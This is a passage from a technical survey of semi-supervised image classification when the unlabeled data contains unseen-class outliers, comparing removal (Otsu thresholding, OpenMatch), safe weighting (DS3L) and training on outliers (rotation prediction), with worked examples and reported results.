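An unlabeled cat resembles labeled cats, whose target is 0, so the network has difficulty outputting 1 for it. Its output might settle at 0.7. A truck resembles only other images with a target of 1, so its output might be 0.98. Once 0.7 becomes the cat's new target, training pushes its output up less, and the output falls further in later epochs. Yu and colleagues took the idea from work on mislabeled data, which had shown that networks trained at a high learning rate are slow to memorise labels that contradict the rest.

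The method still needs a cut between low and high scores, and it finds one with Otsu's method, a technique from 1979 for splitting the pixels of an image into dark and bright. Otsu's method tries every cut and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0 \, w_1 \, (m_0 - m_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of the scores on each side and $m_0$ and $m_1$ their means. Take six images with outlier scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.90:

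| Cut between | Shares | Means | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 2/6, 4/6 | 0.075, 0.563 | 0.053 |
| 0.20 and 0.35 | 3/6, 3/6 | 0.117, 0.683 | 0.080 |
| 0.35 and 0.80 | 4/6, 2/6 | 0.175, 0.850 | 0.101 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 5/6, 1/6 | 0.300, 0.900 | 0.050 |

The method automatically chooses the third cut as the threshold and uses the four images below it for semi-supervised training.

However, the formula favours groups of similar size and puts the threshold in the wrong place when outliers are rare. Suppose ten inliers score 0, ten more score 0.3 and a single outlier scores 0.9. Cutting off the outlier alone gives a value of 0.026, while cutting between 0 and 0.3 gives 0.031. Otsu's method picks the cut with the larger value, so it throws out half the inliers. It would also split a pool with no outliers.

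Yu and colleagues saw this failure when they varied the number of scene photographs in the pool:

| Outliers added | MixMatch error | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11.8% | 15.2% |
| 5,000 | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| 10,000 | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| 20,000 | 29.7% | 14.2% |

The main attraction of filtering is that the model's error hardly depends on the number of outliers in the unlabeled pool. But if the pool is nearly clean, the model does better without the filter, and people usually don't know in advance how clean a pool is. Yu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by hand in such cases.

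With 10,000 outliers and 250 labels, the learned score had an AUROC of 98.9% for TinyImageNet images and 99.8% for scenes. The filter kept over 99% of the CIFAR-10 inliers in both cases. These figures probably overstate how well it detects unseen classes. All the outliers came from other datasets or were random noise, so the detector could learn any difference between datasets, including how the images were resized. Yu and colleagues also tried the six-species task, where animals and vehicles come from the same dataset. The vehicles lowered MixMatch's accuracy by about three points, and the filter recovered about two. It kept 98% of the inliers, and 94% of the images it kept were inliers.

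On house-number images with 250 labels, the filter kept only 83% to 89% of the inliers. Accuracy still rose slightly, because there were 68,007 unlabeled digits and training did not need all of them.

### One-vs-all classifiers and the hardest negative

Saito and colleagues designed OpenMatch so that the threshold would not depend on the make-up of the pool. OpenMatch adds a one-vs-all classifier for each seen class to the ordinary softmax classifier, and all of them share the same features. The classifier for class $j$ outputs the probability $p^j(\text{in} \mid x)$ that the image belongs to class $j$ and the probability $p^j(\text{out} \mid x)$ that it does not, which add up to 1. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the values of $p^j(\text{in} \mid x)$ for the six species don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to 0 for a truck.

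The labeled images train these classifiers through the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ova}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \Big[ -\log p^{y_b}(\text{in} \mid x_b) \;-\; \min_{i \neq y_b} \log p^{i}(\text{out} \mid x_b) \Big]$$

The first term trains the true class's classifier to accept the image. The second trains only one other classifier to reject it, the one that comes closest to accepting it (the hardest negative).

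Suppose the dog classifier accepts a labeled dog with a probability of 0.80, which makes the first loss term $-\log 0.80$, or 0.22. The cat classifier rejects the dog with a probability of only 0.60, while the other four reject it with 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The second term uses only the hardest rejection, so it is $-\log 0.60$, or 0.51. Averaging over all five would have diluted it to 0.14, and training would have done little to make the cat classifier exclude dogs. Using the hardest negative places each classifier's boundary where its class meets the most similar other class.

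This loss includes no examples from unseen classes, such as trucks. It relies on the assumption that a boundary tight enough to keep cats out of the dog class will also keep trucks out. That assumption seems reasonable for inputs far from every seen class but weak for wolves, which may be closer to dogs than any other seen class is.

Two further losses bring in the unlabeled images. The first, entropy minimisation, pushes every one-vs-all output away from 0.5:

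$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{em}} = -\frac{1}{\mu B} \sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in \{\text{in},\, \text{out}\}} p^j(t \mid u_b) \log p^j(t \mid u_b)$$

An output of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.69 and an output of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.20, so the loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident. The loss does not depend on whether the classifier is right, so minimizing it moves an outlier that starts at 0.55 towards acceptance.

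The second is the part that Saito and colleagues present as new, a consistency loss for the detector. The program crops the same image in two random ways, $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$, and penalises any difference between the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oc}} = \frac{1}{\mu B} \sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in \{\text{in},\, \text{out}\}} \big| p^j(t \mid \mathcal{T}_1(u_b)) - p^j(t \mid \mathcal{T}_2(u_b)) \big|^2$$

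Saito and colleagues avoid turning either prediction into a hard label, a step FixMatch uses, because an outlier has no labeled images near it to make such a label trustworthy. If the predictions for both crops of a truck are 0.4, the loss is zero and does not force the truck into a class.

The complete loss adds the usual cross-entropy on labeled images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, and the FixMatch loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}}$:

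$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ova}} + \lambda_{\text{em}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{em}} + \lambda_{\text{oc}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{oc}} + \lambda_{\text{fm}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}}$$

The entropy weight $\lambda_{\text{em}}$ is 0.1, and the consistency weight $\lambda_{\text{oc}}$ is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100. For the first 10 of 512 epochs, $\lambda_{\text{fm}}$ is 0, so training uses no pseudo-labels. After that, $\lambda_{\text{fm}}$ is 1, and FixMatch runs on the images the detector accepts.

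OpenMatch uses its softmax classifier to pick the most likely class for an image, then rejects the image if the one-vs-all classifier for that class gives it an "in" probability below 0.5. It ignores the other one-vs-all classifiers. The model uses the same rule at test time to output either a class or "outlier".

### One cat and one truck

This example applies OpenMatch's steps, with invented numbers, to two unlabeled photographs in the six-species task, one of an oddly posed cat and one of a truck.

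Early in the warm-up, softmax gives the cat photograph a cat probability of 0.55, and the cat classifier accepts two crops of it with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.50. Softmax gives the truck a horse probability of 0.80. The horse classifier gives it 0.62 on one crop, where the wheels are out of view, and 0.30 on the other.

The truck's consistency loss is large, $2 \times 0.32^2$ or about 0.20 from the horse classifier alone, and minimising it draws the truck's two outputs together, say to 0.46. The cat's two outputs hardly differ and settle near 0.53. Entropy minimisation then pushes the cat's output up and the truck's down, while training on the labeled images keeps adjusting the boundary. By the end of epoch 10, the output might be 0.70 for the cat and 0.25 for the truck.

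The first selection keeps the cat and rejects the truck. The cat's softmax confidence is only 0.80, below FixMatch's threshold of 0.95, so it gets no pseudo-label yet. Clearer photographs of cats do get pseudo-labels, and after some epochs of training on them, the model might give this cat 0.96. The cat then enters the loss with the label "cat". By that time, the model's confidence that the truck is a horse may well have risen to 0.97. Plain FixMatch would train on the truck as a horse, but OpenMatch leaves it out.

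But OpenMatch removes the truck only from the pseudo-label loss. The truck stays in the consistency and entropy losses throughout training, so it still affects the shared features. OpenMatch also redoes the selection every epoch, so it can readmit a cat it rejected earlier or drop a truck it accepted.

The warm-up can also have the opposite effect. If the cat's outputs had met at 0.47 and the truck's at 0.54, entropy minimisation would have pushed the cat out and the truck in, and FixMatch would then have started training on the truck labelled as a horse.

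### OpenMatch's results

Saito and colleagues compared four methods with 100 labels per class. On ImageNet-30, a subset of ImageNet with 30 classes, they labeled 10% of the images, or 130 per class. Each cell gives the seen-class error, then the AUROC:

| Collection (seen / unseen classes) | Labeled only | FixMatch | Yu and colleagues | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 30.5%, 64.7% | 29.8%, 60.4% | 13.7%, 98.2% | 7.1%, 99.7% |
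| CIFAR-100 (55 / 45) | 27.3%, 79.9% | 27.3%, 75.8% | 27.9%, 80.7% | 24.1%, 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (80 / 20) | 34.7%, 73.9% | 34.1%, 66.1% | 33.6%, 73.2% | 29.5%, 86.8% |
| ImageNet-30 (20 / 10) | 20.9%, 80.3% | 12.9%, 88.6% | 13.6%, 93.8% | 10.4%, 96.4% |

With 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10, OpenMatch had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 20.3% for the method of Yu and colleagues. With 400 labels per class, OpenMatch's error rate fell to 5.9%.

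The margins are much narrower on CIFAR-100, where the older filter did no better than the labeled-only baseline when there were 55 seen classes. Saito and colleagues attribute this to Otsu's method. On ImageNet-30, plain FixMatch already improved greatly on the baseline. They suspect that the outliers in this dataset are easy to tell apart from the seen classes, so the confidence threshold alone excludes most of them.

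Saito and colleagues turned FixMatch off and measured the AUROC for detecting unseen classes with and without the consistency loss. On CIFAR-10, adding the loss raised the AUROC from 60.5% to 81.3% with 50 labels per animal class, and from 75.8% to 96.8% with 400. Applying the same kind of loss to the softmax classifier, roughly as UASD does, gave 70.6% and 88.5%, about half of the gain or a little more. Running FixMatch on the accepted images then raised the 50-label figure from 81.3% to 99.3%. Detection and classification therefore help each other here, since better pseudo-labels improve the features, and better features make the vehicles, which are the unseen classes, easier to detect.

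The detector also recognised kinds of outliers that were not in its pool. On four other collections, including house numbers and scenes, the CIFAR-10 model had an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 91.6% for a model trained with the labels of all the animal images but without the pool. Training on unmarked outliers apparently helped more than thousands of extra labels did. But it didn't help more for every kind of outlier. On photographs of flowers, the ImageNet-30 version of OpenMatch got 80.8%, and its fully labeled counterpart got 88.2%.

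Saito and colleagues acknowledge that OpenMatch can have trouble detecting outliers that look like inliers. Their tests give little evidence of how serious this problem is, because related CIFAR-100 classes were either all seen or all unseen. They also used 50 extra labeled images per seen class on CIFAR to choose settings, which doubles the number of labels needed in the tests with 50 labels per class.

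### When the detector rejects most of the inliers

The main objection to removal is that the detector may also reject useful images of known classes. It learns what a dog looks like from the labeled dogs. If there are only five, all photographed from the side, it may find a dog seen from the front as unfamiliar as a truck and reject it. The classifier then never trains on that image and doesn't develop the features that would have made it recognisable, so the detector keeps rejecting similar images. This loop resembles confirmation bias, except that the model misses useful training data instead of learning wrong labels.

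*Diversify and Conquer* calls the problem over-rejection and reports a rerun of the older methods with far fewer labels than their inventors had used. These are the errors on the six-species task, with all ten classes in the pool:

| Labels per species | Labeled only | FixMatch | Yu and colleagues | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.2% | 14.4% | 57.7% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 69.6% | 11.5% | 52.1% | 46.3% |
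| 25 | 65.5% | 7.6% | 32.5% | 38.2% |

Both filters beat the labeled-only baseline, but plain FixMatch does much better than either. Chen, Shao and colleagues got nearly the same result in 2026, with error rates of 16% for FixMatch and 53% for OpenMatch at five labels per species.

OpenMatch's balanced accuracy in the first rerun suggests that over-rejection is indeed the cause. This measure, taken on test images of all ten classes, averages the accuracy on seven categories, the six species and "outlier". A model that answered "outlier" to everything would get one of the seven categories fully right and score 14.3%. OpenMatch scored 14.1% with five labels per species and 14.5% with ten. Its softmax classifier identified about half of the animals correctly, so the detector must have been rejecting nearly all of them.

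It is unclear from the reruns how OpenMatch and FixMatch compare when labels are less scarce, because the FixMatch results differ widely. Saito and colleagues reported an error of 29.8% for FixMatch with 100 labels per species, while the rerun found 7.6% with only 25. Saito and colleagues used 128 unlabeled images per step to save computing time, while the rerun used the standard 448 and reported each model's best epoch. Whatever the reason for the gap, a better-trained FixMatch would have left OpenMatch with a much smaller lead, or none. OpenMatch's results also varied on ImageNet-30 with 5% of the images labeled, with an error of 36.5% in one rerun and 13.3% in the other.

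Supporters of removal have two standard replies to the objection. The first is that a warm-up gives the detector time to learn before the unlabeled pool has its full influence. UASD raises the weight of the unlabeled loss slowly, Yu and colleagues train the detector alone for 100 epochs, and OpenMatch holds FixMatch back for 10. A warm-up protects against errors from too little training, but it helps less when the detector has few labeled examples to learn from, such as only five dogs. *IOMatch* (2023), which trains on outliers instead of removing them, makes the point that when labels are very scarce, the detector still rejects many inliers after a warm-up.

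The second reply is soft consistency, which lets the detector learn from the whole pool without any labels. It raised AUROC by 21 points at 50 labels per species, so it can make up for a good deal of missing supervision. But OpenMatch also used the consistency loss in the reruns, and it was not enough at 5 or 10 labels per species. The loss rewards consistent predictions even when they are wrong, such as when the detector classifies two crops of the same dog as "not a dog".

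### Detectors since 2025

More recent methods mostly accept the objection and try to build a detector that needs less from the labels.

*Diversify and Conquer* replaces the one-vs-all classifiers with ten ordinary classifiers, or heads, that share their features. Each head trains on the labeled images and on its own pseudo-labels, and an extra loss makes the heads' predictions on unlabeled images as independent of one another as possible. Labeled dogs hold all ten heads to the same answer for dogs. Nothing holds them to the same answer for trucks, so one head may drift towards "horse" and another towards "frog". The detector then scores each image by how far the heads agree:

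$$s(u) = \text{average over pairs of heads of } \exp\big(-\lVert p_i(u) - p_j(u) \rVert_1\big)$$

Two heads with identical predictions score 1, and two that are certain of different species score $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. UASD also detects disagreement, but between epochs of a single model, where it arises by accident.

After rescaling and smoothing the scores, the method uses Otsu's method to set a threshold. It reduces the weight of images below the threshold instead of discarding them, because *Diversify and Conquer* found that rejecting too much did more harm than rejecting too little. If the threshold is 0.6, an image that scores 0.3 keeps a weight of $(0.3/0.6)^{1.5}$, or 0.35, in the pseudo-label loss. The method's errors on the six species were 10.3%, 8.3% and 6.7% with 5, 10 and 25 labels, a few points below FixMatch's at five labels and about one point below at 25. Part of the improvement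 comes from another loss that trains the features on outliers as a separate class, not from removal. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, adding that loss raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%, while the disagreeing heads without that loss improved on FixMatch by only 1.5 points.

CaliMatch (Bae et al., 2025) keeps OpenMatch's detector and warm-up but aims to reduce overconfidence. It calibrates both the softmax classifier and the detector, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To do this, it sorts validation images into bins by confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 80% of the images in the top bin, a labeled dog image that falls into that bin gets a training target of 0.80 for "dog" and 0.04 for each other species, instead of the usual 1 and 0.

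CaliMatch also changes the rejection rule. With $p_k$ the calibrated softmax probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ the calibrated "in" probability from its one-vs-all classifier, an image has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{k} p_k(u)\, q_k(u) > 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_k p_k(u) > 0.95$$

Suppose the softmax gives a truck a 0.97 probability of being a horse, but the horse classifier accepts it with a probability of only 0.30. Multiplying the two probabilities for each class and adding the products gives about 0.29, so the truck is excluded. Bae and colleagues report better results than OpenMatch and several later methods on five datasets. Calibration is limited, however, because the images that set its targets all show seen classes. The model learns how often it confuses a cat with a dog, but nothing directly about how it responds to trucks.

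*LoFT* (2025) starts from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data. A first filter keeps only the unlabeled images that this model classifies confidently before it has seen any of the labels. A second filter uses the same model's outlier detection after fine-tuning. Starting from a pretrained model should help because, as Saito and colleagues pointed out in 2021, a network trained on ImageNet often separates inliers from outliers before any further training, whereas OpenMatch had to learn everything from scratch. However, the first filter is still a confidence threshold, so near outliers can pass it.

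*LoFT* is meant for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. According to Yuan and colleagues, the older detectors OpenMatch and CaliMatch assume classes of equal size and do poorly when the unlabeled data is imbalanced.

In *Let the Void Be Void*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) use the detector to control an additional loss on the features. Their classifier trains on pseudo-labels as in plain FixMatch, without the detector filtering them. If both softmax and the one-vs-all classifier are confident that an image is a dog, the loss pulls its features towards the average dog. If either is unsure, the loss instead pushes the features mildly away from all six species, most strongly from those the image most resembles. An oddly posed cat that fails the test isn't pulled towards the average cat, but it can still get a pseudo-label.

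With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-10, this method had a seen-class error of 8.0% and an AUROC of 94.9%, averaged over kinds of outliers that were in the unlabeled pool and kinds that were not. The highest AUROC among the four earlier methods compared was 87.8%. One of the four, by Fan and colleagues, had already kept OpenMatch's one-vs-all detector but stopped using it as a filter for the classifier.

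## The case for weighting unlabeled inputs so that they cannot do harm

Removing outliers depends on a detector, and OpenMatch's detector rejected almost everything when given five labels per species. Supporters of weighting have a more modest requirement, which is that a method should above all do no worse than the labeled-only baseline, whether or not it can identify outliers. Researchers call a method that meets this requirement "safe".

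The argument for the standard is that anyone who has the labels can always train a baseline on them alone, usually in minutes. Adding unlabeled data that makes the model worse than this baseline wastes time and lowers accuracy. The damage may also go unnoticed, because someone with 60 labels has few to spare for testing.

In *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call safety the "Holy Grail" of the field. Earlier safe methods mostly used simpler models than neural networks and assumed that labeled and unlabeled data came from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues' method, DS3L (Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning), weights each unlabeled input and adjusts the weights according to how they affect the model's performance on the labeled data. An input's class matters only through that effect, so the method can keep the weight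 of a wolf that helps the model recognise dogs and remove the weight of a cat with the wrong pseudo-label.

### Two nested problems

DS3L consists of an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem fits the network's parameters $\theta$ to $n$ labeled inputs and $m$ weighted unlabeled ones:

$$\hat\theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m} w(x_i;\alpha)\, \Omega(x_i;\theta)$$

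Here $h$ is the network's prediction, $\ell$ the loss on a labeled input and $\Omega$ the loss on an unlabeled one, which could be FixMatch's. The weighting function $w$ is a small network with its own parameters $\alpha$. The outer problem chooses the $\alpha$ whose resulting classifier has the lowest loss on the labeled data:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i;\hat\theta(\alpha)), y_i\big)$$

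Solving this exactly would mean training a classifier to the end for every candidate weighting. DS3L instead alternates single steps, an approximation that Guo and colleagues took from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018):

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{inner}}(\theta_t, \alpha_t)$$

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \eta_\alpha \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

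The labeled loss $L_{\text{outer}}$ doesn't contain $\alpha$ directly, but $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the weights used to compute it. Writing $g_L$ for the gradient of the labeled loss and $g_i$ for that of unlabeled input $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx -\eta_\theta \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m} (g_L \cdot g_i)\, \nabla_\alpha w(x_i;\alpha_t)$$

The product $g_L \cdot g_i$ is positive if a step that reduces the unlabeled input's loss also reduces the labeled loss, and negative if that step increases the labeled loss.

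Suppose the network has only two parameters and the gradient on the labeled data is $(2, 1)$. An unlabeled image of a cat has gradient $(1, 1)$, and an unlabeled image of a truck that the model misclassifies as a horse has gradient $(-1, -2)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each unlabeled image have its own weight, starting at 0.5, with $\eta_\theta = 0.1$ and $\eta_\alpha = 1$.

1. The combined gradient is $(2, 1) + 0.5\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(-1, -2) = (2, 0.5)$, and the network takes a step against it.
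2. The cat's product with the labeled gradient is $2 + 1 = 3$, and the truck's is $-2 - 2 = -4$.
3. The cat's weight rises by $0.1 \times 3$ to 0.8, and the truck's falls by $0.1 \times 4$ to 0.1.

One more step like this would bring the truck's weight to zero. In DS3L itself, one function sets the weights of all the images, so lowering one truck's weight also tends to lower the weights of similar-looking trucks.

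### What the safety theorem guarantees

Let $\hat R(\theta)$ be the average loss on the $n$ labeled inputs, and $\theta_{SL}$ the parameters that minimise it without any unlabeled data. Guo and colleagues' safety theorem states that

$$\hat R(\hat\theta) \le \hat R(\theta_{SL})$$

If some weighting gave a higher labeled loss than $\theta_{SL}$, setting every weight to zero would lower it, because the inner problem then becomes labeled-only training. This proof requires a weighting function that can output zero for every unlabeled input, and an exact solution to both the inner and outer problems. Alternating single steps doesn't solve them exactly.

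Even with exact solutions, the guarantee is weak. By definition, no parameters have a lower labeled loss than $\theta_{SL}$, so the two sides of the inequality must be equal. The theorem guarantees only that DS3L fits its training labels as well as the baseline does. A large network can fit 60 labeled digits perfectly in many ways, and all of them satisfy the theorem, including those that do badly on new digits. Giving every unlabeled example zero weight is also always an exact solution, so the two-level problem as stated gives no reason to use unlabeled data. Any benefit has to come from how training proceeds before the network has fitted the labels.

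Guo and colleagues also state that the labeled loss never rises from one step to the next if the loss is smooth and the gradients are limited in size. But a gradient of limited size can still point in any direction. If the truck's gradient in the example had been four times as large, the first step would have raised the labeled loss before the truck's weight could fall.

A further theorem limits how much worse the learned weighting can perform on new data than the best possible one. This bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d \ln(n)/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in $\alpha$ and $n$ is the number of labels. Guo and colleagues put $d$ in the hundreds, far below the millions of parameters in a classifier. But with $d = 100$ and the 2,400 labels of the six-species task, the bound at 95% confidence is more than 1.1, which rules nothing out because the proof assumes that the loss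 lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about half a million labels. The proof also treats the labeled loss as a measurement on fresh data, although the classifier has trained on those same labels.

### DS3L in experiments

Guo and colleagues tested DS3L on two tasks while varying the share of outliers in the unlabeled pool. One task used six classes of handwritten digits, with 10 labels per class and 30,000 unlabeled images. The other was the six-species task, with 400 labels per species and 20,000 unlabeled images. Many of the older methods did worse than the labeled-only baseline once 40% of the pool was outliers, while DS3L still beat the baseline with more than 60% outliers. DS3L also detected outliers better than softmax confidence did. On the six-species task, its AUROC was 95.6% with 10% outliers and 89.5% with 60%, compared with 92.3% and 85.0% for confidence.

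A later comparison was less favourable. It came from the developers of RETRIEVE, a two-level method that, as *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) describes it, selects the most informative unlabeled inputs and trains on those. They ran DS3L with virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalises a model for changing its prediction under small, deliberately chosen distortions. The errors were:

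| Task | Outliers in the pool | Labeled only | VAT | DS3L with VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six species | 25% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 21.2% |
| Six species | 50% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 22.4% |
| Six species | 75% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Six digits | 25% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Six digits | 50% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Six digits | 75% | 7.0% | 11.9% | 7.9% |

DS3L improved on plain VAT everywhere, but it did worse than the labeled-only baseline in the last row. This does not contradict the safety theorem, because these are errors on test images. The 2018 reweighting method, which has no shared weighting function, did worse still. With 75% outliers, its errors were 26.6% on the species and 12.5% on the digits, both higher than plain VAT's.

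Two-level training can also be slow. Guo and colleagues estimate that DS3L takes about three times as long as ordinary semi-supervised training. In the comparison on the six species, DS3L took 89 hours, VAT alone took 30 hours, and the labeled-only baseline took 13 minutes. RETRIEVE took only 17 hours because it trains on part of the pool. It beat the baseline in all six tests, but its own developers ran those tests.

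### Weights that overfit the labeled set

DS3L uses the same labels to train the classifier and to evaluate the weights. Once the classifier has fitted those labels, $g_L$ is close to zero, and so is its product with any other gradient. The weight on a truck image then stops falling, no matter how harmful the image is.

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this effect for very wide networks trained on partly wrong labels, with a small trusted set to guide the example weights. They proved that training passes through three phases. First, the weights of correctly labeled examples rise to 1 while those of mislabeled ones fall to 0. The weights then stay there until the loss on the trusted set is nearly zero. After that, nothing guarantees that the mislabeled examples remain excluded, and in an experiment on digits their weights slowly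 rose again. The proof assumes that examples of the same class pull the network in similar directions and examples of different classes pull it in opposing ones, which may not hold for outliers.

An obvious remedy is to judge the weights on labels that the classifier hasn't trained on. Ren, Yeh and Schwing did this in *Not All Unlabeled Data are Equal* (2020), with a separate weight for every unlabeled input. They estimated each weight's effect with influence functions, which approximate how a fully trained model would change if one example counted for more, and they saved time by treating only the last layer as trainable. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and no outliers, this lowered FixMatch's error from 5.23% in their own run to 5.05%. But the weights relied on another 1,024 labeled images, about four times as many as the classifier trained on, and the error kept falling as that set grew from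 64 to 5,000. The classifier could have trained on those labels too, so a fair labeled-only baseline would use all 1,274.

Learning fewer weights may reduce the number of labels needed. In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) sorted the unlabeled digit images into 20 clusters and learned one weight per cluster. Accuracy held up with as few as 25 validation images, though digits are an easy test.

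A simpler safeguard is to train both models and keep whichever is more accurate on held-out labels. This catches large failures but not small ones. With 60 held-out digits and a true accuracy of 93%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points, more than three times DS3L's shortfall in the last row of the table.

### Outliers that the weights do not stop

A wolf that the model labels "dog" might have the gradient $(2, 0.5)$ in the earlier example. Its product with the labeled gradient is 4.5, so its weight rises to 0.95, above the cat's. The labeled loss contains no wolves, so the outer problem does not penalize the model for labeling them as dogs. Supporters can reply that safety applies only to the seen classes, and that a wolf which helps the model recognise dogs does no harm there. This is a good reply if the labeled dogs are representative, but if they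 are not, a wolf can reduce the loss on them and still make the model worse on other dogs.

Far outliers can do damage through batch normalization even when their loss has a weight of zero. Many image networks use batch normalization to rescale each unit's values by their mean and spread over the current batch. If a unit gives 1 and 3 for two cats and 20 for a truck, the mean is 8 instead of 2, so the truck changes the cats' rescaled values whatever the weight on its loss. The safety proof relies on all-zero weights giving the same result as training on the labeled data alone, which is no longer true.

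Zhao and colleagues measured the effect with VAT on handwritten digits, with outliers making up half of the pool. The far outliers were pictures of clothing, and the near ones were blends of two digits from different classes:

| Network | No outliers | Far outliers | Near outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With batch normalization | 97.2% | 75.0% | 89.9% |
| Without it | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.4% |

Without batch normalization, the clothing images barely lowered accuracy, so nearly all of their damage came through the batch statistics. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the learned weights in the statistics too, replacing the mean with $\sum_i w_i x_i / \sum_i w_i$. With a weight of 0 for the truck and 1 for each cat, the mean in the example is 2 again. The correction depends on accurate weights, so a wolf with a weight of 0.95 would still affect the statistics almost as much as if it were unweighted.

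### Safe methods since DS3L

He, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Parameters Should be Treated Equally*, argue that neither removing outliers nor giving them less weight eliminates their harm. They work on the network's parameters instead, and find that only some of them are essential. *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) keeps soft weights but computes them from the uncertainty of two classifiers, without an outer optimization problem. The weights determine how strongly each input counts as a member of one extra class. Such methods aim to be safe, but they lack even DS3L's limited guarantee, because a weight based on uncertainty isn't tied to the labeled-only baseline.

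Recent theory offers stronger guarantees under stricter conditions. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) starts with an estimate based on labeled data and subtracts a correction computed partly from the unlabeled inputs. With enough data, the result never has higher variance than the original estimate. In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), a learner pools the labeled, unlabeled and test inputs and finds the supervised method that would do best on that pool. It can compete with supervised learners with no more labels than they need, but the number of unlabeled inputs it requires grows with the square of the number of labels.

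Both results concern performance beyond the training labels, which DS3L's safety theorem does not cover. But both use the unlabeled inputs to learn about the distribution the labeled inputs came from, and a pool that contains trucks comes from a different distribution. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) concludes that, despite research on safety, unlabeled data can still bring no gain or make a deep network significantly worse in practice.

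## The case for training on unseen-class inputs

Removal and weighting both aim to keep truck images from harming an animal classifier, but some researchers train on those images deliberately. A photograph of a truck has edges, shadows and backgrounds like any other photograph, so a network can learn general visual features from it. It also gives the network an example from outside the six species, which no labeled image does.

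Methods use an unseen-class image by giving the network a task that needs no class label, adding a class for "none of these", or keeping the confident seen-class label that FixMatch assigns. Most also add losses or layers, which might improve a classifier even if the pool contained no outliers. To credit a gain to the outliers, an experiment has to keep the method fixed and remove only the outliers. Many ablations remove a loss instead, which also changes the training on inliers.

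### Tasks that need no class label

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Trash to Treasure*, used rotation. The program turns every image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and an extra output of the network has to tell which turn it was. With $q_{i,j}[j]$ the probability given to the correct turn for image $i$ in position $j$, and $N$ labeled and unlabeled images in a batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}} = -\frac{1}{4N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{4} \log q_{i,j}[j]$$

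The target is the angle by which the program rotated the image, so it is correct whether the image shows a truck or a cat. To predict the angle, the network has to recognise things like wheels and legs and learn which way up they belong.

For the first 50,000 steps, Huang and colleagues train on rotation prediction with the whole pool, while also training the classifier and an outlier detector on the labeled images. For the next 200,000 steps, the classifier also learns from unlabeled images, but only those that pass the detector, so the method still removes outliers from the classification loss. The detector estimates whether an image matches its predicted class, and Otsu's method sets the cut-off.

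In their ablation, 10,000 images from TinyImageNet served as outliers. UDA, the method they built on, resembles FixMatch but uses the full list of class probabilities as its target. The figures are seen-class accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | 50 CIFAR-100 classes, 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 39.7% | 53.2% |
| Labeled images and rotation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| UDA | 88.8% | 64.8% |
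| UDA and rotation | 90.7% | 70.1% |
| UDA, rotation and the detector | 91.5% | 73.2% |

Rotation helps in every comparison, though the gain over UDA on CIFAR-100 may be smaller than it looks, because Huang and colleagues elsewhere report 66.7% for UDA in the same setting. The table doesn't show that outliers caused the gains, since the pool also held tens of thousands of inliers and the network learned from rotating those too.

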